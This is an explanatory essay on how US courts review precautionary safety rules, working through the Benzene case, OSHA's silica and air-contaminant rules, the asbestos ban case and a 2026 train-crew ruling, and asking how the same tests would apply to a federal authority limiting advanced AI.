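# How US courts review precautionary safety rules, and what that means for limits on advanced AI

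## What does a court check when a safety rule is challenged?

US federal agencies write most of the detailed rules on dangerous products and activities. Congress gives an agency power over a subject by statute, such as railways or toxic chemicals at work, and the agency issues rules that companies are legally bound to follow. A company, a state or anyone else harmed by a rule can ask a federal court to cancel it. This is called judicial review, and the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets its basic rules.

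Safety rules are hardest to review when they are precautionary, meaning that they restrict an activity before anyone has proved or measured its harm. The agency has no count of victims, and the companies that bear the cost can fairly ask what they are paying for. Courts have faced this problem with benzene, asbestos and nuclear waste. It would be extreme for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Some researchers fear that AGI could cause deaths on a vast scale, others think the danger is remote, and there is no record of past disasters for estimating the odds. If Congress created a federal authority to limit AGI, companies could challenge its rules in the same courts, which would probably apply the same tests.

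### From statute to lawsuit

A long dispute over the size of train crews shows how the process works. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, described the dispute in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026).

In 1970 Congress directed the Secretary of Transportation to issue railroad safety regulations "as necessary". The Secretary passed that power to the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA). For decades the FRA set no minimum crew size, while railroads cut crews from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, and in some cases to one. In July 2013 an oil train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, and the explosions and fires killed 47 people. The FRA proposed a two-person minimum in 2016 but withdrew the proposal in 2019, saying its accident data did not show one-person crews to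 be less safe. Another appeals court cancelled the withdrawal, and the FRA made a new proposal in 2022.

The APA itself requires only a few steps to make a rule, as *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (Pierce, 2026) explains. The agency publishes a notice of its proposal, lets the public comment, and attaches to the final rule a concise statement of its basis and purpose. It must follow the same steps to amend or repeal a rule. Appeals courts have gone beyond the APA by requiring the notice to foreshadow the final rule and disclose the data behind it, and they expect the agency to answer every well-supported criticism. For large rules, a White House office also examines the agency's estimate of costs and benefits. The evidence, comments and reasoning from this process make up the administrative record, which is normally all that a reviewing court considers.

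The Federal Railroad Administration took comments on its proposed crew-size rule for 146 days and received about 13,500, more than 98.5 percent of them in favour. The final rule, issued in April 2024, was milder than the proposal, which would have banned one-person crews on trains with hazardous cargo. It requires two crew members by default. Smaller railroads can often run with one after notifying the agency, but the largest must first persuade the agency that one person would be "as safe or safer" than two. Six railroads and two trade associations sued in five appeals courts, and a judicial panel picked the Eleventh Circuit at random to hear the case. In August 2026, thirteen years after Lac-Mégantic, two of the three judges upheld the rule.

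### Power, facts and reasons

A court reviewing a challenged safety rule asks whether Congress gave the agency the power to make it, whether the record supports the agency's view of the facts, and whether the agency explained its choice rationally. The court must decide the question of power before it reviews the agency's reasoning, as Bolinder (2026) argues in a Georgetown law journal.

For forty years, agencies had an advantage in disputes over their legal powers. Under *Chevron* (1984), a court had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if the judges would have read it differently. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still draw on an agency's view, especially one it has held from the start.

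Sometimes, however, the best reading of a statute is that Congress left a choice to the agency. Congress can do this explicitly, as when it required nuclear companies to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard" and told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define the phrase. It can also use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Judges then decide the limits of the agency's power and, within those limits, check only that the agency reasoned properly. Loper Bright also doesn't govern review of an agency's factual findings and policy choices. The Supreme Court noted that the Administrative Procedure Act itself makes that review deferential. Courts therefore now give no deference to an agency's misreading of its statute, but still give considerable deference to its debatable judgments about danger.

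Judges decide independently whether an agency has the power to make a rule, but they review its evidence under an "exceedingly deferential" standard. A challenger therefore does better to present a complaint about evidence as a complaint about power. The railroads argued that "as necessary" let the Federal Railroad Administration act only where a rule was essential to safety, so weak evidence would leave it with no power at all. They relied on the Benzene case of 1980, where a similar argument had succeeded. The Eleventh Circuit instead read the phrase as letting the agency choose when and what to regulate, and asked only whether the crew rule reasonably related to the statute's purpose. In a footnote, the majority suspected that the railroads had framed their challenge as one about power to avoid the deferential standard.

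Federal statutes use two standards for reviewing the evidence behind a rule. The APA's general test, which applies to the whole decision, forbids action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Under the substantial evidence test, the record must contain enough proof for a reasonable person to reach the agency's finding. The APA reserves this second test for formal, trial-like proceedings, but Congress has also written it into some safety statutes for ordinary rules. In practice the two tests mostly lead to the same result, because an agency that adopts a finding no reasonable person could draw from the record has also acted arbitrarily. The Eleventh Circuit calls both "exceedingly deferential", but the judges who struck down the federal asbestos ban in 1991 treated substantial evidence as the stricter test.

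The FRA had no statistics showing that one-person crews were more dangerous. It had six research reports on matters such as fatigue and how crews share mental work, evidence that the rate of accidents due to human error rose more than 40 percent between 2013 and 2022, a trend towards longer trains, and doubts about a new automatic braking technology. It also had testimony, including a former engineer's account of a conductor who ran out onto the nose of the train and saved a small child on the track who had not responded to the horn or the bell. The Eleventh Circuit majority found this sufficient and held that agencies may act without "gold-standard quantitative data". Judge Branch, dissenting, called it speculation because the agency had not connected the accidents to the number of people on board. That is a fair criticism of the accident figures, but the majority upheld the rule because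 it accepted testimony and the agency's expert judgment in place of the missing data.

The test for an agency's reasons comes from the Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), a case about the repeal of a car-safety rule. An agency has to study the relevant data and give "a satisfactory explanation for its action", and must show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". Its rule will normally fail if the agency

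- relied on factors that Congress did not mean it to weigh;
- "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem";
- gave an explanation that "runs counter to the evidence before the agency"; or
- decided something "so implausible that it could not be ascribed to a difference in view" or to expertise.

Judges may not replace the agency's policy judgment with their own. They also may not uphold a rule for a reason the agency never gave, so any reason missing from the final rule's explanation is of little use to the agency's lawyers later.

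An agency is easy to accuse of failing to consider an "important aspect" of a problem, because an opponent can nearly always find something it passed over. In the crew case, the FRA estimated that its rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years, but left out the wages of second crew members whom railroads would otherwise have dropped. Its estimate for the 2016 proposal, up to $27.7 million, had included such wages. Judge Branch thought the omission alone was enough to strike down the rule. She also faulted the FRA for reversing its 2019 findings on largely the same evidence. The Eleventh Circuit majority answered that railroads could avoid the expense by winning approval for one-person crews, and that wages had made up only about $2 million of the earlier estimate once the agency allowed for exceptions.

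Agencies sometimes lose under this test. In the same month, the same court cancelled a Department of Transportation order that had ended a joint venture between Delta and a Mexican airline. The department had not explained why it departed from its earlier decisions, according to Notice & Comment's *Eleventh Circuit Review—Reviewed*.

### If the agency loses

Under the APA, courts must "hold unlawful and set aside" agency action that breaks the law. *To Vacate or Not to Vacate* (Mizelle 2023), written by a federal judge, points out that federal courts have for decades understood those words to allow vacatur, the cancelling of a rule. After vacatur, the restriction is gone until the agency completes a new rulemaking. A court can instead order remand without vacatur, which sends the rule back for better reasoning but leaves it in force in the meantime. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in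 Washington that hears many cases against agencies, chooses between the two under *Allied-Signal* (1993) by weighing how serious the error is and how much disruption vacatur would cause. With a safety rule, this choice can matter as much as the ruling on the law, since an agency may need years to repair a faulty explanation. A court can also suspend a rule before it decides the case, as the Supreme Court did in *Ohio v. EPA*.

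There is some doubt about whether "set aside" means "cancel for everyone." The Supreme Court left the question open in *United States v. Texas* (2023), and the Congressional Research Service's *“Set Aside” and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* says it may become more pressing after *Trump v. CASA* (2025), which curbed nationwide injunctions. Some lower courts have held that *CASA* does not limit vacatur, and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief* describes one such ruling.

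### Risk and uncertainty

Economists distinguish risk, where the probability of a harm is known, from uncertainty, where it is not. Car insurers deal with risk, because they can estimate the probability of a crash from the records of millions of past drivers. An agency that knows the probability of an accident can likewise calculate whether a rule is worth having. If an accident that would cost $5 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in any year, the expected harm is $5 million a year, so a rule that prevents it for $3 million a year is worth having. An agency that does not know the probability cannot make this calculation. It may have good grounds to think the accident is possible and still be unable to tell whether preventing it is worth $3 million or $300 million a year.

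Precautionary rules tend to face this kind of uncertainty, partly because the best evidence would be the accidents the agency wants to prevent. The Eleventh Circuit majority observed that demanding statistical certainty would force the FRA to wait for crashes. But if missing data never counted against an agency, it could restrict almost anything by describing a possible disaster. *State Farm* requires a rational connection between the facts and the agency's choice, but does not specify how much evidence is enough.

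The effect of missing data has also varied from case to case. When the FRA withdrew its first proposal for two-person crews in 2019, it also tried to stop states from requiring them. The court that cancelled the withdrawal in 2021 objected that the agency had no reliable data to support what amounted to a national one-person rule. Five years later, the same lack of data did not defeat the two-person rule. This was partly because Congress had told the FRA to treat safety as "the highest priority", and partly because of the rule's design. Railroads that win special approval for one-person crews must report safety data every year, so the agency can monitor them as it gathers more evidence.

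### How hard should judges look?

Since the 1970s, many judges and scholars have held that a court should take a "hard look" at an agency's reasoning, or at least make sure the agency took a hard look at the problem. In practice, the court searches the record for criticisms the agency didn't answer and alternatives it didn't examine. *Responding to Alternatives*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, traces the duty to address alternatives at least to *State Farm* and finds that lower courts, particularly the D.C. Circuit, often invoke it.

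Gersen and Vermeule (2016), in *Thin Rationality Review*, argue that this asks too much of agencies, which have limited time, money and information. Under uncertainty, an agency may sensibly choose a workable policy without ranking it against every alternative, and its experts cannot always explain what they know in terms a generalist judge can test. On their view, a court should ask only whether the agency acted on reasons, and a lack of time to find out more can be one of them. They add that the Supreme Court already works this way. Agencies lost five of the 64 arbitrariness challenges it decided from its 1982 term onwards. Their model case is *Baltimore Gas* (1983), in which the Court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission assume, when licensing plants, that permanently stored waste would not leak, and told judges to be "most deferential" towards predictions "at the frontiers of science".

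That record should be discounted somewhat, because the Supreme Court chooses its cases and may prefer those in which a lower court has overreached. Gersen and Vermeule accept that this selection matters. They also accept that agencies do somewhat worse in the D.C. Circuit, where the results are closer to what an ordinary agency can expect. Their count also ends before some prominent agency defeats, including the 2020 ruling against the repeal of DACA, a programme that defers deportation for immigrants who came as children.

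Pierce defends demanding review for a different reason. Each new president now tries to reverse the last one's programme, and requiring agencies to produce reasons and evidence keeps national policy from changing sharply every four or eight years. Yet he concedes that this requirement has little basis in the text of the APA. In 1935, in the last major ruling on arbitrariness before Congress passed the Act, the Supreme Court upheld a rule merely because the agency's lawyer could suggest a plausible justification for it. The present justices, most of whom stress statutory text, could overrule *State Farm* on that basis, though Pierce hopes they will not.

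### Two questions about an AGI authority

Lenient review would make it easier for an agency to impose a limit on weak evidence, but also for the next administration to lift that limit on equally weak evidence. This raises two questions about an AGI authority, a federal body with statutory power to limit the training or release of the most capable AI systems. The first is whether courts would strike down its precautionary limits because nobody could state the odds of catastrophe. The second is whether they would let it relax those limits at will.

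As of December 2026, Congress has not given any federal body a general power to stop a company from training or releasing an AI system because the system might be catastrophic. Agencies do have narrower powers over AI developers, such as export controls and the terms of government contracts.

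## What did the Benzene case require an agency to prove?

The requirement that an agency show how large a risk is before regulating it comes mainly from the Benzene case, *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). The Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down a limit on workers' exposure to benzene that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had set in 1978. The five justices in the majority did not agree on a single rationale, so later courts had to work out what rule the case established.

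### The evidence and the bill

Benzene is a liquid that evaporates quickly. In 1976 American industry produced about 11 billion pounds of it for motor fuel, solvents, detergents and pesticides, and more than a million workers breathed some of it on the job. Years of exposure to moderately high concentrations can destroy the body's ability to make blood. In 1971 OSHA limited benzene in workplace air to 10 parts per million (ppm). Its research arm, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), thought this was low enough to prevent such blood diseases.

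By 1976 researchers had also established that benzene causes leukaemia, at least at high exposures. The next year NIOSH reported at least a fivefold excess of leukaemia among people who had worked at two Ohio factories in the 1940s. NIOSH wrongly put their exposure at zero to 15 ppm, and OSHA relied on the NIOSH report to issue an emergency limit of 1 ppm. An appeals court blocked the emergency limit, so OSHA proposed a permanent one at the same level and issued it in February 1978.

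By then OSHA had conceded that the Ohio study did not show leukaemia below 25 ppm. Only one study, by the Dow Chemical Company, still suggested a leukaemia risk near the existing limit. It found three leukaemia deaths among 594 Dow workers, compared with 0.2 expected at the normal rate, and the three men had apparently never been exposed to more than 2 to 9 ppm. Dow's researchers did not regard this as proof, because the three men had probably worked with other suspect chemicals and there were no leukaemia deaths among workers with much heavier exposure.

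OSHA filled the gap with a general policy on substances that cause cancer. Unless someone proved that a safe level existed, OSHA assumed there was none and set the limit as low as the industry could achieve without ruin. It therefore asked the public whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible level, rather than whether 10 ppm was dangerous. An industry witness used a dose-response curve, which plots how risk rises with exposure, to calculate that the new limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years. OSHA replied that the data were too poor for such a curve and that it had to choose the most protective feasible limit anyway. It called the benefits "likely to be appreciable" but did not estimate them.

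The costs were easier to estimate. OSHA expected companies to spend about $266 million on equipment, $187 million to $205 million on first-year operations, and $34 million a year after that. The rule would reduce benzene exposure for about 35,000 workers. The initial cost per worker was $1,390 in rubber manufacturing and $82,000 in the part of the refining industry that made benzene, where only 300 workers would benefit.

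### From a definition to a test

The case depended on two provisions of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. Section 3(8) defines a workplace standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". Section 6(b)(5), which covers toxic materials, requires the Secretary of Labor, who acts through OSHA, to ensure "to the extent feasible" that "no employee will suffer material impairment of health". The government relied on the second provision and thought the first required little more than that a standard be rational. The companies argued that the two together required a standard's benefits to be roughly in proportion to its costs.

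Justice Stevens accepted neither position in his plurality opinion, the leading opinion on the winning side when no opinion has a majority. He began with the word "safe" in section 3(8). He reasoned that if a standard exists to make workplaces safe, the agency must first find that they are unsafe. But "safe" does not mean free of risk, since few people would call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe. A workplace is unsafe only if it threatens workers with a significant risk of harm. OSHA must therefore find that such a risk exists, and that a change in practice would remove or reduce it, before section 6(b)(5) requires it to choose the most protective feasible limit. Because OSHA had made no such finding, Stevens left open whether it also had to weigh costs against benefits.

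He found support in the Act's history. Senator Dominick had objected to an early draft that protected workers from "any" impairment of health, asking what employers were supposed to do about mosquitoes in Florida. Congress changed the word to "material". Its committees had also discussed much greater hazards than benzene at 10 ppm. According to one report, 20,000 of 50,000 insulation workers were expected to die of diseases caused by asbestos.

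Stevens also worried about how far OSHA's policy would reach. NIOSH had listed 2,415 possible workplace carcinogens, and the policy would have allowed OSHA to impose heavy costs for each confirmed one, however small the danger. He refused to infer such a broad power without "a clear mandate" from Congress, an early form of what lawyers now call the major questions doctrine. He added that if the Act let OSHA regulate without showing a significant risk, it might unconstitutionally give away Congress's power to make law.

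OSHA had argued that the companies should have to prove a safe level, because otherwise the agency would have to wait for workers to die. Stevens answered that whoever proposes a rule normally carries the burden of proof. Congress had required pesticide makers to prove that their products are safe, but it had not put that burden on the companies here. OSHA therefore had to show, with substantial evidence, that it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 ppm presented a significant risk.

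The agency has to show that a significant risk probably exists, not that any worker will probably die. The risk itself can be quite small. For example, Stevens said that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water "clearly could not be considered significant", but that if regularly breathing petrol vapour killed one person in a thousand, a reasonable person "might well" consider the risk significant. He left it to the agency to draw the line between these two risks, which differ by a factor of a million, and accepted that it would do so "largely on policy considerations".

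He set further limits on his own demand, which was "not a mathematical straitjacket":

- The agency can find a risk significant without working out precise odds, and its evidence can fall well short of scientific proof.
- It may make conservative assumptions, which risk protecting workers too much rather than too little, if "a body of reputable scientific thought" supports them.
- It may draw on animal experiments. OSHA had done so for vinyl chloride, after 100 of 200 animals exposed to 50 ppm died within 11 months.
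- It may require air monitoring and medical tests below the limit it sets, and tighten the limit if the results show harm.

OSHA lost even on these terms because it had never made a finding of significant risk. Its explanation of the benzene rule ran to 184 printed pages without citing section 3(8). Stevens expressly declined to say whether the evidence could have supported such a finding.

### A sum from the benzene record

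The evidence did allow a rough estimate. The industry witness put the toll of current exposure at no more than two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA now normally measures risk over a working life of 45 years, and the witness's figure converts as follows:

- 2 deaths ÷ 6 years × 45 years = 15 deaths
- 15 deaths ÷ 30,000 workers = 0.0005, or 0.5 excess deaths per 1,000 workers

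"Excess" deaths are deaths beyond the number that would have occurred without the exposure. The calculation assumes that the same 30,000 people stay in their jobs for 45 years. The resulting risk is half of Stevens's one in a thousand.

The Dow study gives a higher figure, 4.7 excess deaths per 1,000 workers. That is three deaths minus the 0.2 expected, divided by 594 workers, with no adjustment for a full working life.

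Neither figure is reliable. The industry's estimate averages over many workers who breathed far less benzene than the limit allowed, so it probably understates the danger to someone who spent a career at 10 ppm. In one survey, only seven of 496 exposed petrochemical workers were above 5 ppm. The Dow figure depends on three deaths that other chemicals may have caused. Even so, if OSHA had presented both estimates and explained why it believed the true risk was nearer the higher one, it would have done much of what Stevens asked.

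### The other opinions

Chief Justice Burger joined Stevens's whole opinion but wrote separately to stress that, once the Secretary had properly considered the facts, it was up to the Secretary, not the courts, to judge whether a risk was significant.

Justice Powell joined most of the plurality opinion, but not the part containing the burden of proof and the numerical illustrations. He read OSHA's explanation more generously than the plurality did, as including a fallback argument that the hazards were serious enough to justify the expense. He then asked whether the evidence supported that argument. He did not think the Act requires the agency to quantify the risk in every case. In his view, if substantial evidence showed that existing methods were too imprecise for a reasonable estimate, the agency could rely on "the weight of expert testimony and opinion" to find a significant risk. Powell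 thought the question close but concluded that OSHA had failed on this record. He would also have struck down the rule because OSHA had not explained why its benefits justified its costs.

Justice Rehnquist cast the fifth vote on constitutional grounds, in an opinion no other justice joined. He argued that Congress had to choose between weighing lives against money and protecting lives at any expense short of an industry's collapse. Instead, it wrote "to the extent feasible", which he called "a legislative mirage" because each senator could see in it what he liked. In his view, the phrase gave OSHA no guidance on where to set a limit when no safe level was known, and gave courts no standard for reviewing that limit. He would have struck down the first sentence of section 6(b)(5) for such substances and returned the decision to Congress.

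Justice Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, said the plurality had invented its test. He argued that Congress routinely puts phrases like "reasonably necessary or appropriate" into statutes, and that courts had always taken them to mean that a rule must reasonably relate to the statute's purpose. In his view, Stevens had used this general definition to weaken a specific command that "no employee" should suffer "material impairment of health."

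Marshall's main concern was what would happen when scientists could not quantify a risk. Leukaemia caused by benzene can take from two to more than 20 years to appear, few employers had kept records of past exposure, and companies had only recently been required to reduce levels towards 10 ppm. Direct evidence about low exposures would therefore not exist for a long time. If courts demanded a realistic estimate, OSHA could not act in the meantime, and the uncertainty would fall "squarely on the shoulders of the American worker". If they accepted a rough one, the agency would have to base it on arbitrary assumptions and present a policy choice to the public as a measurement.

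Stevens answered that OSHA had not tried to estimate the risk, and had rejected the industry's curve partly because it believed that only absolute safety was acceptable. He is more persuasive on this point, since the record contained enough evidence for at least a crude range. Marshall is more persuasive on the wording of the Act. Neither section 3(8) nor section 6(b)(5) contains the word "significant", although Stevens could reply that section 6(b)(5) still applies once the agency has found a significant risk.

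### What is binding

Four justices (Stevens, Burger, Stewart and Powell), one short of a majority, agreed that the Act requires a threshold finding of significant risk. Only the first three endorsed the passage containing the "more likely than not" standard, the numerical illustrations and the remark about a straitjacket, although Powell also put the burden of proof on OSHA.

A majority of the Supreme Court endorsed the threshold finding the following year in the Cotton Dust decision, making it settled law. Appeals courts have since treated it as binding on OSHA's permanent health standards. They also quote the passage that only three justices joined, including the odds it gives, though the passage sets no numerical cutoff. In 1980, as Marshall pointed out, five justices (the four dissenters and Powell) rejected the idea that OSHA can never act on a risk it cannot quantify.

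Stevens derived the test from the wording and structure of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, so it does not automatically apply to agencies whose statutes are worded differently. In the train-crew case, the railroads argued unsuccessfully that it applied under the statute that governs railroads.

### OSHA learns to count

OSHA soon began to apply the test to its own proposals, and sometimes decided against acting. In 1985 it considered lower dust limits for cottonseed oil mills. According to a Justice Department brief, the medical experts all agreed that the dust was more than a nuisance and recommended medical checks for the workers. OSHA nevertheless found too little evidence that the dust posed a significant risk and that lower limits could substantially reduce it.

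In 1987, nine years after its first permanent benzene rule, OSHA issued a new one with the same 1 ppm limit, this time supported by numerical estimates of the leukaemia risk. A year earlier, the D.C. Circuit had written in *In re United Steelworkers of America, AFL-CIO-CLC* that it was "undisputed that benzene poses significant health risks". Marshall had anticipated this outcome, writing that the Court might accept an identical rule if OSHA reviewed the evidence and found the risk significant on conservative assumptions.

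OSHA then tried to set limits faster. Its limits for most chemicals dated from 1971 and came largely from 1968 recommendations by a private body of industrial hygienists. In 1989 the agency covered 428 substances in a single rule, tightening 212 limits, creating 164 new ones and leaving 52 unchanged. Companies sued because they thought the limits were too strict or poorly supported, and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, sued because it thought they were too weak.

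In 1992 the Eleventh Circuit struck down the whole rule in *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA*. The court held that OSHA could combine substances in one proceeding but had to support each limit with its own evidence. OSHA had estimated that the rule as a whole would prevent 683 deaths and 55,000 illnesses a year, but except for the carcinogens, it had not estimated or explained the risk from each substance. It based the limit for bismuth telluride on one study, in which animals showed almost no effects at several times the permitted concentration, and cited no studies for fumes from aluminium welding. Some limits also looked too weak. OSHA calculated that its new limit for vinyl bromide would still leave 40 excess deaths per 1,000 workers, and said it lacked the time and resources to set a lower one.

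OSHA argued that nobody had developed mathematical models for most substances that do not cause cancer. The Eleventh Circuit was unconvinced because the agency had estimated the risks of lead and cotton dust. The court required OSHA to "quantify or explain" each risk to a reasonable degree, so an agency that could not produce a number might still satisfy the court with a good explanation. OSHA had mostly offered neither a number nor a good explanation.

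The court held back its order while the government considered an appeal (OSHA, 1993). OSHA returned to enforcing the older limits in March 1993, according to *Federal Occupation Safety and Health Standards*, a training page from NOAA, the federal ocean and weather agency. Substances that got their first limit in 1989 had no older limit to enforce. Margaret Seminario of the AFL-CIO told the Multinational Monitor (1992) that the court's reasoning "was not incorrect, but the outcome was extreme and unfortunate". She would have kept the limits that nobody had challenged and sent only the disputed ones back to OSHA.

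### Silica

OSHA did much better in 2017 with a rule on silica, a dust from stone, sand and concrete that scars the lungs. The rule cut the limit to 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air, from 100 in most industries and 250 in construction. In the D.C. Circuit's *North America's Building Trades Unions v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (2017), the judges rejected every challenge that industry brought. OSHA had estimated the excess risk from 45 years of exposure at the old general limit and at the new one:

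| Excess cases per 1,000 workers | At 100 micrograms | At 50 micrograms |
|---|---|---|
| Death from silicosis | 11 | 7 |
| Death from any non-cancerous lung disease, including silicosis | 85 | 44 |
| Death from lung cancer | 11 to 54 | 5 to 23 |
| Silicosis, fatal or not | 60 to 773 | 20 to 170 |
| Death from kidney disease | 39 | 32 |

Some of these estimates are very uncertain. The highest figure for silicosis at the old limit is about thirteen times the lowest, and the D.C. Circuit admitted that OSHA's attempt to reconcile the studies was "not airtight". It upheld the finding because even the lowest figure described a significant risk. The kidney estimate looks precise but was weaker support for OSHA's case, because it came from a single pooled analysis with much less data. The judges said the kidney estimate might well have failed if OSHA had relied on it alone.

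OSHA also used a model with no safe threshold for silica, much like the assumption behind the 1978 benzene rule. It cited studies that found lung cancer risks at 36 and even 10 micrograms, and concluded that any safe level probably lay below the new limit, though it did not claim to know that there was none. The court accepted the assumption in the silica rule, where OSHA had supported it with evidence and used it as one step in calculating the risk, rather than in place of a finding about risk as it had in 1978.

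OSHA and the D.C. Circuit have come to treat Stevens's illustration almost as a rule. OSHA treats one death per 1,000 workers as a level at which it must regulate, and the D.C. Circuit called 0.1 percent the Supreme Court's "benchmark". Although Stevens was talking about deaths, the court applied the benchmark to brick workers, 1.4 percent of whom had small abnormalities on their chest X-rays that were probably silicosis.

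### Did the decision paralyse OSHA?

An early law journal comment, *The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances*, called the Benzene ruling "a major setback" for the agency. The later record does not support Marshall's greater fear, that the ruling would leave the government "powerless" where the evidence was incomplete. Courts accepted OSHA's risk findings for cotton dust, ethylene oxide, asbestos and silica, often on disputed evidence, and OSHA reissued the benzene limit unchanged. Marshall also predicted that the courts would eventually abandon the plurality's approach, but they have not.

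The stronger complaint is that the Benzene decision slows regulation. OSHA concluded in the 1990s that its silica limits needed replacing but didn't issue the new rule until 2016. By its own estimate that rule prevents 642 deaths a year, so each year of delay did serious harm. The Benzene decision is only partly responsible, because OSHA was slow from the start and must also show that every affected industry can meet a new limit. By 1988 it had issued only 24 standards for particular substances, while several thousand new chemicals had entered workplaces since its creation. But the duty to justify each limit separately made it very hard to catch up. The Eleventh Circuit accepted that a detailed analysis of all 428 substances may have been impossible in the time OSHA had allowed itself, and told the agency to ask Congress for a different law.

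The rules that survived also dealt with hazards that had already produced evidence of harm. For silica, asbestos and cotton dust, researchers could study large numbers of sick workers and compare their exposures. Direct evidence was scarce for benzene at low concentrations, but even there researchers could estimate the risk from known deaths at higher concentrations.

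## Why did an appeals court strike down the asbestos ban?

In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), eleven years after the Benzene decision, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit struck down most of an asbestos ban that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had spent ten years preparing. The judges accepted that asbestos is dangerous, but they required much more from EPA than a finding of significant risk. They objected to how the agency had chosen its remedy and how it had counted the costs and the lives saved.

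### Ten years of work

Asbestos is a fire-resistant mineral fibre that manufacturers once used in products such as brakes and floor tiles. Breathing the dust can scar the lungs and cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs. By low estimates, asbestos killed about 300,000 Americans in the twentieth century, according to *Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild, 2023), a history of the ban that draws on EPA's archives.

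Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, companies had to submit new chemicals to EPA before selling them, but could go on selling tens of thousands of existing ones, including asbestos, without any safety tests. Section 6 let EPA restrict an existing chemical only if it found an "unreasonable risk" to health or the environment. EPA then had to protect the public adequately "using the least burdensome requirements" from a list that ranged from a total ban to warning labels and record-keeping.

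EPA made asbestos its test case for section 6. It announced its plans in 1979, had a panel review more than 100 studies, and proposed a ban in 1986. By one senator's later count, the record ran to 45,000 pages. The final rule of July 1989 banned most products in three stages:

- from August 1990, flooring, clothing, roofing felt, pipeline wrap and any new uses;
- from August 1993, most brakes and similar "friction products";
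- from August 1996, the remaining brakes, along with cement pipe, shingles and roof coatings.

It spared a few uses, such as rocket engines, for which EPA knew of no affordable substitute.

EPA estimated that the rule would save 202 lives by 2000, or 148 after discounting, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. That is $2.2 million to $4.0 million per life, or $3.0 million to $5.4 million per discounted life. The cost per life varied widely between products, with brakes accounting for nearly three-quarters of the lives saved.

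### The options EPA skipped

The court objected mainly that EPA had compared only two situations, one with no further regulation under TSCA and one with no asbestos manufacturing at all. EPA had considered five versions of a ban, but they differed only in their dates. It had rejected warning labels, stricter workplace rules and reliance on other agencies without calculating how many lives each would save and what it would cost.

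EPA did this because it believed that no level of exposure was safe, and because OSHA could protect only workers and the consumer safety agency only consumers, while asbestos released fibres from the factory to the rubbish tip. The Fifth Circuit agreed that EPA could use TSCA to regulate a product throughout its life. But Congress had not told EPA to reduce risk to zero, so the lack of a safe level did not prove that a ban was necessary.

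The judges therefore required EPA to start with the least burdensome option, work out its costs and benefits, and move to a stricter one only if the milder one left too much risk. A ban is the strictest option, so it carries the heaviest burden of proof. Procurement law has a related test for whether "less intrusive measures" would deal with a risky supplier. If Congress gave an AGI authority a statute worded like the old TSCA, the authority would have to show that testing, security requirements or monitoring would not be enough before it could prohibit a training run.

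EPA also overstated the ban's benefits by comparing it with existing workplace conditions rather than with the best controls already available. The companies claimed that stricter controls could cut workers' exposure to asbestos from brakes by as much as 90 percent. If they were right, and deaths rise in proportion to exposure, a ban would save only the tenth of the lives at stake that controls could not.

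### Dangerous substitutes

People who couldn't buy asbestos brakes or pipes would buy replacements, and EPA had declined to assess how dangerous those were. The agency argued that regulators should not delay action on a well-understood hazard until they had measured the risk of every alternative. The court rejected this argument, reasoning that "a death is a death", whether asbestos or its replacement causes it.

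Brakes were the harder problem for EPA. A study it had commissioned from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers concluded that the safety of many substitutes needed more research. One author testified that extra deaths from skidding cars would probably outweigh any gain to health. The court was worried about older cars, whose brakes engineers had designed around asbestos, but not about new cars, since nearly all of them already had asbestos-free disc brakes. EPA had assumed that the highway safety agency would soon regulate replacement brakes, but the judges thought the problem might be technical, in which case regulation would not solve it.

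The likely replacements for asbestos-cement pipe were iron pipe and PVC, a plastic made from vinyl chloride, which causes cancer. EPA conceded that making either might carry a cancer risk similar to that of making asbestos pipe. In a separate proceeding, it had estimated that PVC plants caused up to 20 cancer deaths a year, while the pipe ban would save about one life every four years. These figures are only loosely comparable, because the 20 deaths came from all PVC production, which the ban would have increased by only some fraction that EPA had not calculated.

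An agency does not have to seek out and test every substitute, but it must respond once someone presents credible evidence that a likely substitute is dangerous.

### Discounting and the missing years

Discounting means treating a future cost or benefit as worth less than the same amount today. EPA discounted the ban's costs at 3 percent a year, and in some versions of its calculation it also discounted the lives saved. The court held that EPA had to treat costs and lives alike, because otherwise the calculation would shrink a cost in 1999 but not a life saved that year.

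The judges also thought EPA had discounted from the wrong date. Asbestos diseases usually appear decades after exposure, but EPA counted a life as saved in the year of exposure. Suppose a worker avoids exposure today and so avoids a fatal cancer 30 years from now. At 3 percent, the value today of that later life is:

- 1 ÷ 1.03³⁰ = 0.41

EPA's method would have counted it as a whole life. On the court's approach, then, the ban's benefits were smaller than EPA had reported.

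EPA also understated the benefits by counting them for only 13 years, until 2000, and treating every life saved later as an unquantified benefit. A worker who was 20 when the court ruled would face workplace risks for more than 30 years after 2000. EPA and the environmental groups supporting it then relied on the uncounted lives to defend bans that looked very expensive when judged by the counted lives alone.

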